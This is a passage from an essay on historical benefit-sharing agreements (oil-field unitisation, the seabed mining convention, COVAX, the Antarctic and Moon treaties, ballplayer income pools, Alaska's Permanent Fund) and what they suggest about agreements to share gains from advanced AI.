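Duties on successors are simplest to write into a company's contract, which can require any buyer of its AI to accept the gain-sharing clause. They matter most when a firm buys only the models and data centres, because it usually takes on none of the seller's other obligations. A registered claim on the assets, like a mortgage on a house, would give the people owed a share some protection even if the company broke the rule. However, American bankruptcy courts can allow a failed company's assets to be sold free of many earlier claims.

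Agreements of this kind don't bind employees who leave the company that signed. When Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to start a competitor, OpenAI's cap on investors' returns did not apply to the new company. A few dozen researchers may now be worth more than an older model, and they could legally take most of their general knowledge to a company that has not agreed to share its gains.

A law can cover such a start-up, but not a winner in another country. A treaty could cover both companies and governments. Each member would promise a fixed share of its country's AI gains and collect the money from its own companies by law. If the United States later took over OpenAI, it would still owe its share, and China would owe its share whether Moonshot AI or a ministry ran the winning model.

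## Earlier agreements made before anyone knew who would strike it rich

No government has yet promised to share its gains from AI, but people have made similar agreements over oil, seabed metals, vaccines and sporting careers. Some have lasted for decades after it became clear who had gained, while others failed as soon as one party had something worth keeping.

### Oil under several owners' land

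An oil reservoir often lies under land belonging to many people. American law traditionally gives the oil to whoever pumps it out, and oil flows towards active wells. Each company therefore has a reason to drill many wells and pump fast before its neighbours drain the field. But fast pumping releases the underground pressure that pushes oil to the surface, so much of the oil stays trapped.

The remedy is *unitisation*, in which the companies let one of them run the whole field and divide the income by a formula. In the 1940s a trade journal estimated that unitising certain fields early would recover two to five times as much oil as competing companies would. Yet *Contractual Responses to the Common Pool* (Libecap and Wiggins, 1984) reports that by 1947 companies had fully unitised only 12 of some 3,000 American fields.

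*The Influence of Private Contractual Failure on Regulation*, a later study by Libecap and Wiggins (1985), attributes failed agreements to the timing of the talks. Before drilling, every acre looks much like any other, so companies can agree to divide the income by acreage. Once they have drilled, each knows more about its own land than its neighbours do.

Suppose two companies lease equal areas above an oil field that would yield $100 million if they cooperated and $80 million if they raced to pump it. Before drilling, each expects $40 million from a race and $50 million from an equal split, so both would sign an agreement to share. Suppose they instead negotiate after drilling, when one company's engineers think their company has 70% of the oil and the other's think theirs has 60%. The companies now expect $56 million and $48 million from racing. That adds up to $104 million, more than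 the field can yield, so no split will satisfy both. On the Prentice field in Texas, companies' estimates of how porous the rock was differed by 60% to 100%, which helped delay a deal for nine years.

Three sets of rules produced very different results:

| Place | When companies could form a unit | Who had to agree | Share of oil from fieldwide units, 1948 | Share in 1975 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wyoming, mostly federal land | Before drilling | A majority | 58% | 82% |
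| Oklahoma | After developing the field | 63%, by acreage (from 1951) | 9% | 38% |
| Texas | After developing the field | Everyone | 0% | 20% |

The gap might exist partly because companies agree more easily over small or nearly empty fields. Libecap and Wiggins adjusted for average field size and for how much oil each state had already pumped, and Wyoming's share in 1975 was still about 59 percentage points above that of Texas. But federal land also had bigger leases, fewer small companies and a single landlord, and the adjustment doesn't separate the effects of these differences from the effect of timing. Older fields on federal land provide better evidence. Where companies had drilled before they negotiated, talks dragged on and often broke down, as they did in Texas. Companies found Wyoming's largest field, Salt Creek, in 1917 but did not unitise it until 1939.

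The oil fields are the best historical support for the view that rivals should agree early, though they support a narrower claim than Forethought's. In Forethought's model, both sides know the odds and a deal becomes less attractive because one side pulls ahead, whereas the oil-field talks failed because each side had private information.

The federal agreements also insured companies less than they might seem to. The companies shared the cost of exploring by acreage, but agreed in advance that income from any oil would go only to the leases above it. If four companies leased 1,000 acres each and the oil lay under two of the leases, those two companies would split the income and the other two would get nothing.

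### Holdouts, and laws to overrule them

Small companies with a few very productive leases were the hardest to sign up. Unlike a large company with land all over a field, they could not expect to offset a loss on one lease with a gain on another. Many small companies also benefited from state rules that let them drill more densely than their neighbours. One acre in the Texas town of Kilgore had 27 wells.

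The same companies then opposed laws that would have forced them to join. In Texas they blocked compulsory unitisation for at least 26 years. *Land Tenure Patterns and Unitization* argues that their influence doesn't fully explain why the two states chose such different laws, because the way people owned land also mattered.

Oklahoma passed a compulsory unitisation law in 1945 that required 85% support. Opponents tried to repeal it in 1947 and failed. By 1951 unitisation had raised one field's output by 70,000 barrels a day, and the state lowered the requirement to 63% with little argument. In a sample of 261 Oklahoma units, 134 had gone ahead without everyone's agreement. Under a Texas-style rule, a single refusal could have stopped any of those 134 from covering its whole field.

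Bova and colleagues studied a version of the Windfall Clause that takes effect only if every competitor signs, so it has the same weakness as the Texas rule. A law that bound all AI developers once most of them had agreed would be closer to Oklahoma's rule.

Agreements are also easier to reach and keep when there are fewer parties. Six companies were operating on the Yates oil field in Texas in September 1927. They had agreed to limit output within two months of the field's discovery, and they kept to the limits. The East Texas field had 147 companies in March 1931, and limits worked there only while troops occupied the field in 1931 and under federal controls in 1933. The small number of leading AI developers is therefore an advantage, although two of the six companies at Yates held most of the wells, and no AI developer is that dominant.

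### Metals on the ocean floor

Parts of the Pacific floor are covered in potato-sized lumps containing nickel, cobalt, copper and manganese. In the 1970s, when many people expected companies to start mining them soon, governments negotiated over who should benefit. The 1982 United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea declared the seabed beyond national waters "the common heritage of mankind". It set up the International Seabed Authority to license mining and, under *Section 2. Principles Governing the Area*, to share the proceeds fairly "through any appropriate mechanism".

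A much more precise rule in the convention required a company from a rich country to propose an area big enough for two mines and divide it into halves of equal estimated value. The Authority would choose one half and reserve it for developing countries or for its own mining arm, the Enterprise. The company had a strong reason to divide the area fairly because it did not know which half it would get.

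Governments did not know how much the metals would be worth or when mining would pay, but they had a good idea of who would be able to mine. The United States, Japan and several western European countries expected to control most of the technology, so they had little to gain from insurance against being left out. They particularly disliked rules that would make their companies hand technology to developing countries.

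*Understanding Executive Order 14285* (Derrig and Hassanali, 2025) describes how the United States passed its own seabed mining law in 1980 and how France, Britain, Germany, Italy and Japan followed. These countries refused to ratify the convention and recognised one another's licences, which gave their companies a workable alternative to it.

The other governments gave way in 1994. The United Nations' *1994 Agreement Relating to the Implementation of Part XI of UNCLOS* overrides the 1982 rules wherever the two conflict. It removed compulsory technology transfer and delayed the Enterprise, which would start with joint ventures. According to Ecolex, a database of environmental law, it also cancelled a planned review conference. Most of the countries that had stayed out then joined, and the agreement now has 153 parties. By staying out, the countries most likely to profit from seabed mining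 got better terms before anyone had mined commercially.

The United States signed the 1994 agreement but never ratified it or the convention. It still left licensing to the Authority, apart from renewing some old exploration licences, until April 2025. That month, Trump ordered officials to speed up permits for mining in international waters. The Authority had missed targets of 2020, 2023 and 2025 for finishing its mining rules, according to *The United States to Issue Licenses and Permits for Commercial Seabed Mining* (2025). Within days of Trump's order, The Metals Company, a Canadian firm that had tired of waiting, applied to Washington through its American subsidiary.

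A memo from the House Committee on Natural Resources (2026) justifies the American policy as a response to China, which holds more seabed exploration licences than any other country. China says the policy breaks international law. By October, companies had applied for or received American rights to an area about half as large as the one the Authority had already set aside for mining in the main Pacific zone, according to The Maritime Executive's *US Deep-Sea Mining Claim Areas Rival ISA Licenses in Size*. Some of the claims overlap areas the Authority had reserved to benefit developing countries.

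The American government has not yet issued The Metals Company's permit, but the company expects a decision by mid-December (Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026)). In September the government certified the company's exploration application, and conservation groups sued, arguing that officials had kept the documents from the public (Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026)).

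The United States never fully accepted this promise, so although the case seems to support the view that no promise will bind a winner, it is also a case of a likely winner that did not sign. It still faces constraints, because, as Derrig and Hassanali point out, the countries that once recognised American licences no longer do so, and a company that mines without the Authority's approval may struggle to borrow money or sell its metal. Trump's order also asks for a report on "an international benefit-sharing mechanism", though such a mechanism could be much weaker than the one in the convention.

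Another promise in the 1982 convention remains unchanged. A country that drills for oil on its continental shelf more than 200 nautical miles from shore must pay part of the oil's value to the Authority, for other members. It owes nothing for the first five years of production, 1% in the sixth, and one percentage point more each year until the rate reaches 7% in the twelfth. At that rate, a country would owe $70 million a year on a field producing $1 billion of oil a year. Rich coastal countries accepted this as part of a bargain that confirmed their rights to a larger shelf. No country appears to have owed anything yet, which is partly why the promise has survived.

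### The vaccine pool

COVAX came closest to the kind of insurance that Forethought describes. In 2020, when nobody knew which Covid-19 vaccines would work, the World Health Organization and two vaccine alliances, Gavi and CEPI, invited governments to buy doses together from many developers. Richer countries would pay for their own doses, and donors would pay for doses for 92 poorer countries. No member was supposed to get doses for more than 20% of its people until every member had been offered that much.

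COVAX aimed to deliver about two billion doses by the end of 2021. It delivered roughly 900 million, many of them donations from rich countries that had bought too many. By then, about three-quarters of people in rich countries had received at least one dose, compared with about one in ten in the poorest.

Members could also make their own deals, and rich ones did. Britain ordered more than five doses for each resident. The pool helped these countries less, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose each vaccine had an independent 30% chance of working. A country that could afford only one contract would have had a 30% chance of getting a working vaccine, and joining a pool with nine candidates would have raised that to 96%. A country rich enough to sign five contracts would have had an 83% chance without the pool. Buying directly could also get it doses before other countries.

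When several vaccines turned out to work, the main problem became making enough of them. COVAX had relied heavily on a supply agreement with the Serum Institute of India. In March 2021, as infections rose in India, the Indian government held back exports, delaying about 90 million doses due in March and April. Regular shipments to COVAX did not resume until November. The European Union also restricted exports, and Italy blocked a shipment of 250,000 doses to Australia.

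COVAX protected its members against the risk of backing the wrong vaccine, but a government that had made no commitment to COVAX controlled the factory. AI has the same weak point. A contract for computing power might give a foreign customer little protection if the government where the data centres are located decided it needed them itself.

The pool still delivered nearly two billion doses before it closed at the end of 2023, mostly to poorer countries that would have had few without it. Donors paid for much of this. The part of the plan that depended on rich countries pooling their own risks achieved far less.

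### Antarctica and the Moon

Twelve countries signed the Antarctic Treaty in 1959. Seven of them claimed parts of the continent, and the British, Argentine and Chilean claims overlapped. The treaty neither approved nor rejected any claim, but it banned military bases and let members inspect one another's stations. It did not divide the continent's minerals, whose value nobody knew.

Any of the Antarctic Treaty's leading members could have called its 30-year review since 1991, but none has. The members agreed on rules for mining in 1988, but Australia and France refused to ratify them. In 1991 the members banned mining instead, which they found easier than agreeing on how to share it. The ban becomes easier to reconsider from 2048.

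This supports the view that the division should wait. The review date did not start the kind of race that an expiry date on an AI deal might. But mining in Antarctica would still be extremely expensive, so no country has given up much by waiting, whereas an AI lead would be worth using immediately.

Far more governments have joined the main space treaty than a later one that also committed them to sharing the Moon's resources. Under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, no country may claim the Moon as its territory, and exploration should benefit all countries. More than 100 countries have joined, including all the major space powers. The Moon Agreement of 1979 made the Moon's resources the common heritage of mankind and committed its members to set up a system for sharing them once mining was about to become possible. Fewer than 20 countries belong, and the United States, Russia and China are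 not members.

The United States did not join the Moon Agreement, even though it would have given up nothing at the time by joining. Having little to give up early on is therefore not enough to persuade a country that expects to be among the winners. In 2015 the United States gave its citizens the right to own what they mine in space, arguing that owning the ore is different from claiming the land.

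### Ballplayers and founders

Most minor-league baseball players never earn much, but a few become extremely rich. Since about 2017, some have successfully insured one another by joining pools in which each member promises the others about a tenth of any major-league pay above a threshold.

Suppose ten players each have a 10% chance of earning $30 million, and anyone who does splits $3 million equally among the other nine. A player who fails has a 61% chance that at least one of the others succeeds, and receives about $333,000 from each who does. On average, each player pays in $300,000 and gets the same amount back.

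A star with a 50% chance of success would expect to pay $1.5 million into this pool and get back $300,000, so he would probably stay out or look for other stars to pool with. Start-up founders who pool some of their shares face the same problem, because those who know their company is doing well have the least reason to join.

Players can also sell part of their future pay to an investor. In 2017, when he was 18, Fernando Tatis Jr. sold a tenth of his future earnings to a company called Big League Advance, reportedly for $2 million. Four years later he signed a contract worth $340 million, and in 2025 he sued to cancel his agreement with Big League Advance. Unlike Tatis, a country that had won a decisive strategic advantage could stop paying without going to court.

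### Alaska's oil money

Alaska created its Permanent Fund, the model for several of the AI fund proposals, after it knew it had oil. Drillers found oil at Prudhoe Bay in 1968, and the next year the state sold drilling rights for $900 million, which it soon spent. In 1976 voters amended the state constitution to put at least a quarter of royalties and similar mineral income into a fund and to bar politicians from spending its principal. The fund paid its first dividend, $1,000 per person, in 1982.

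Alaska could wait until after oil was found to decide what to do with the money because it already owned the land. When it became a state in 1959, it gained the right to choose more than 100 million acres of federal land and keep the minerals. It chose the land around Prudhoe Bay before anyone knew how much oil was there. Since the state didn't need whoever struck oil to agree to share the gains, it only had to persuade its own voters to save some of the money.

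This supports having the public take its share by law, particularly as an owner. A government that acquired shares in AI companies now could decide later who should benefit, as Alaska did, provided its own country's companies did well.

The fund also shows that politicians find it easier to break a promise made in ordinary law than one made in the constitution. The constitution has protected the fund's principal for half a century. An ordinary law sets the dividend formula, and since 2016 the state has usually paid less than the formula requires. The state's supreme court ruled in 2017 that this is allowed.

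The oil companies at Prudhoe Bay had to unitise the field when they already knew what it contained. They did not sign until 1977, nine years after the discovery and just before the oil began to flow. Their shares of the oil differed from their shares of the gas, so they disagreed about what to do with the gas. *The Self-Enforcing Provisions of Oil and Gas Unit Operating Agreements* (Libecap and Smith, 1999) uses the field as an example of the conflict and waste that badly designed terms can cause. An AI agreement that gave one party more of the profits and another more of the computing power could create similar disputes.

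### What the surviving agreements have in common

| Agreement | Can everyone calculate their share? | Who can enforce it? | What did members give up before the outcome was known? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oil units on federal land | Yes, by acreage | Courts and the government as landlord | The chance to out-drill neighbours | Most of Wyoming's oil by 1975 |
| Seabed mining rules of 1982 | Only the reserved areas | Nobody, against a country that stays out | Technology and control | Weakened in 1994; the United States now bypasses them |
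| Payments for oil beyond 200 miles | Yes, up to 7% of the value | Other members, weakly | Nothing | Unchanged, but apparently nothing paid |
| COVAX | Yes, doses for 20% of people | Nobody, against governments | Deposits and donations | Less than half of its target on time |
| Antarctic Treaty | No shares to calculate | Members, through inspections | Military use and new claims | Still in force, with mining banned |
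| Moon Agreement | No | Nobody | Nothing | Fewer than 20 members |
| Athletes' pools | Yes, about a tenth of high pay | Courts | Nothing | Still rare |
| Alaska's fund (after the discovery) | Yes, at least a quarter of royalties | Courts and voters | Nothing | Principal intact, dividends cut |

When agreements have moved money from people who could have kept it, anyone could calculate the shares and an outsider could make those people pay. COVAX had clear shares, but nobody could enforce them. The seabed convention made a vague promise of fair sharing, and after more than 40 years there is still no mining income to share.

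A small early sacrifice makes an agreement easier to join, as with the payments for oil far from shore. It does little to keep a winner in the agreement later, and the Moon Agreement suggests it may not even persuade likely winners to sign. The federal government also rewarded companies for joining oil units, by extending their leases for as long as the unit lasted and not counting the land towards the limit on how much one company could lease. Governments could similarly offer faster data centre permits to AI developers that sign a sharing agreement.

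The Antarctic agreement is the exception. It has lasted without assigning shares or relying on an outside enforcer. Its members promised not to take something that none of them could yet profitably use. That is a good reason to agree early on what nobody may do with advanced AI, such as attacking another country's nuclear deterrent, even if governments can't agree on how to divide the gains.

### How far the likeness goes

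Oil unitisation is a reasonable guide to agreements between AI companies in one country. There are few such companies, courts can hold them to a contract, and racing may be wasteful and dangerous for all of them. They might also need help from lawmakers, because an agreement between competitors to pool their profits could face antitrust objections. Antitrust law effectively made unitisation illegal in Texas until 1949.

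The comparison with oil companies is weaker for great powers. No oil company became strong enough to ignore the courts, and the companies still had a reason to cooperate after the drilling. Many formed units late in a field's life, when there was little left to argue about and they needed to pump in water or gas together. A country with a decisive strategic advantage might not need its rival for anything. None of the agreements between states has yet made a country hand over a prize it had already won and wanted to keep.

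AI companies may also know more about their prospects than public rankings suggest. The rankings show several companies close together, but each company knows how its own unreleased models perform and what its latest experiments have found. A company that has privately found something important is like an oil company with a good well that its neighbours don't know about. The time for an easy agreement could therefore end before outsiders see any company pull ahead.

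A simple formula would help, but it's hard to find an equivalent of acreage. Computing power is one candidate, because chips are countable and matter a great deal. However, where states set oil quotas by the number of wells, small companies drilled extra wells to raise their quotas. AI companies whose shares depended on their chips would likewise have a reason to buy more, which would speed up the race. The parties could avoid this by counting everyone's chips as of a single date before the talks began.
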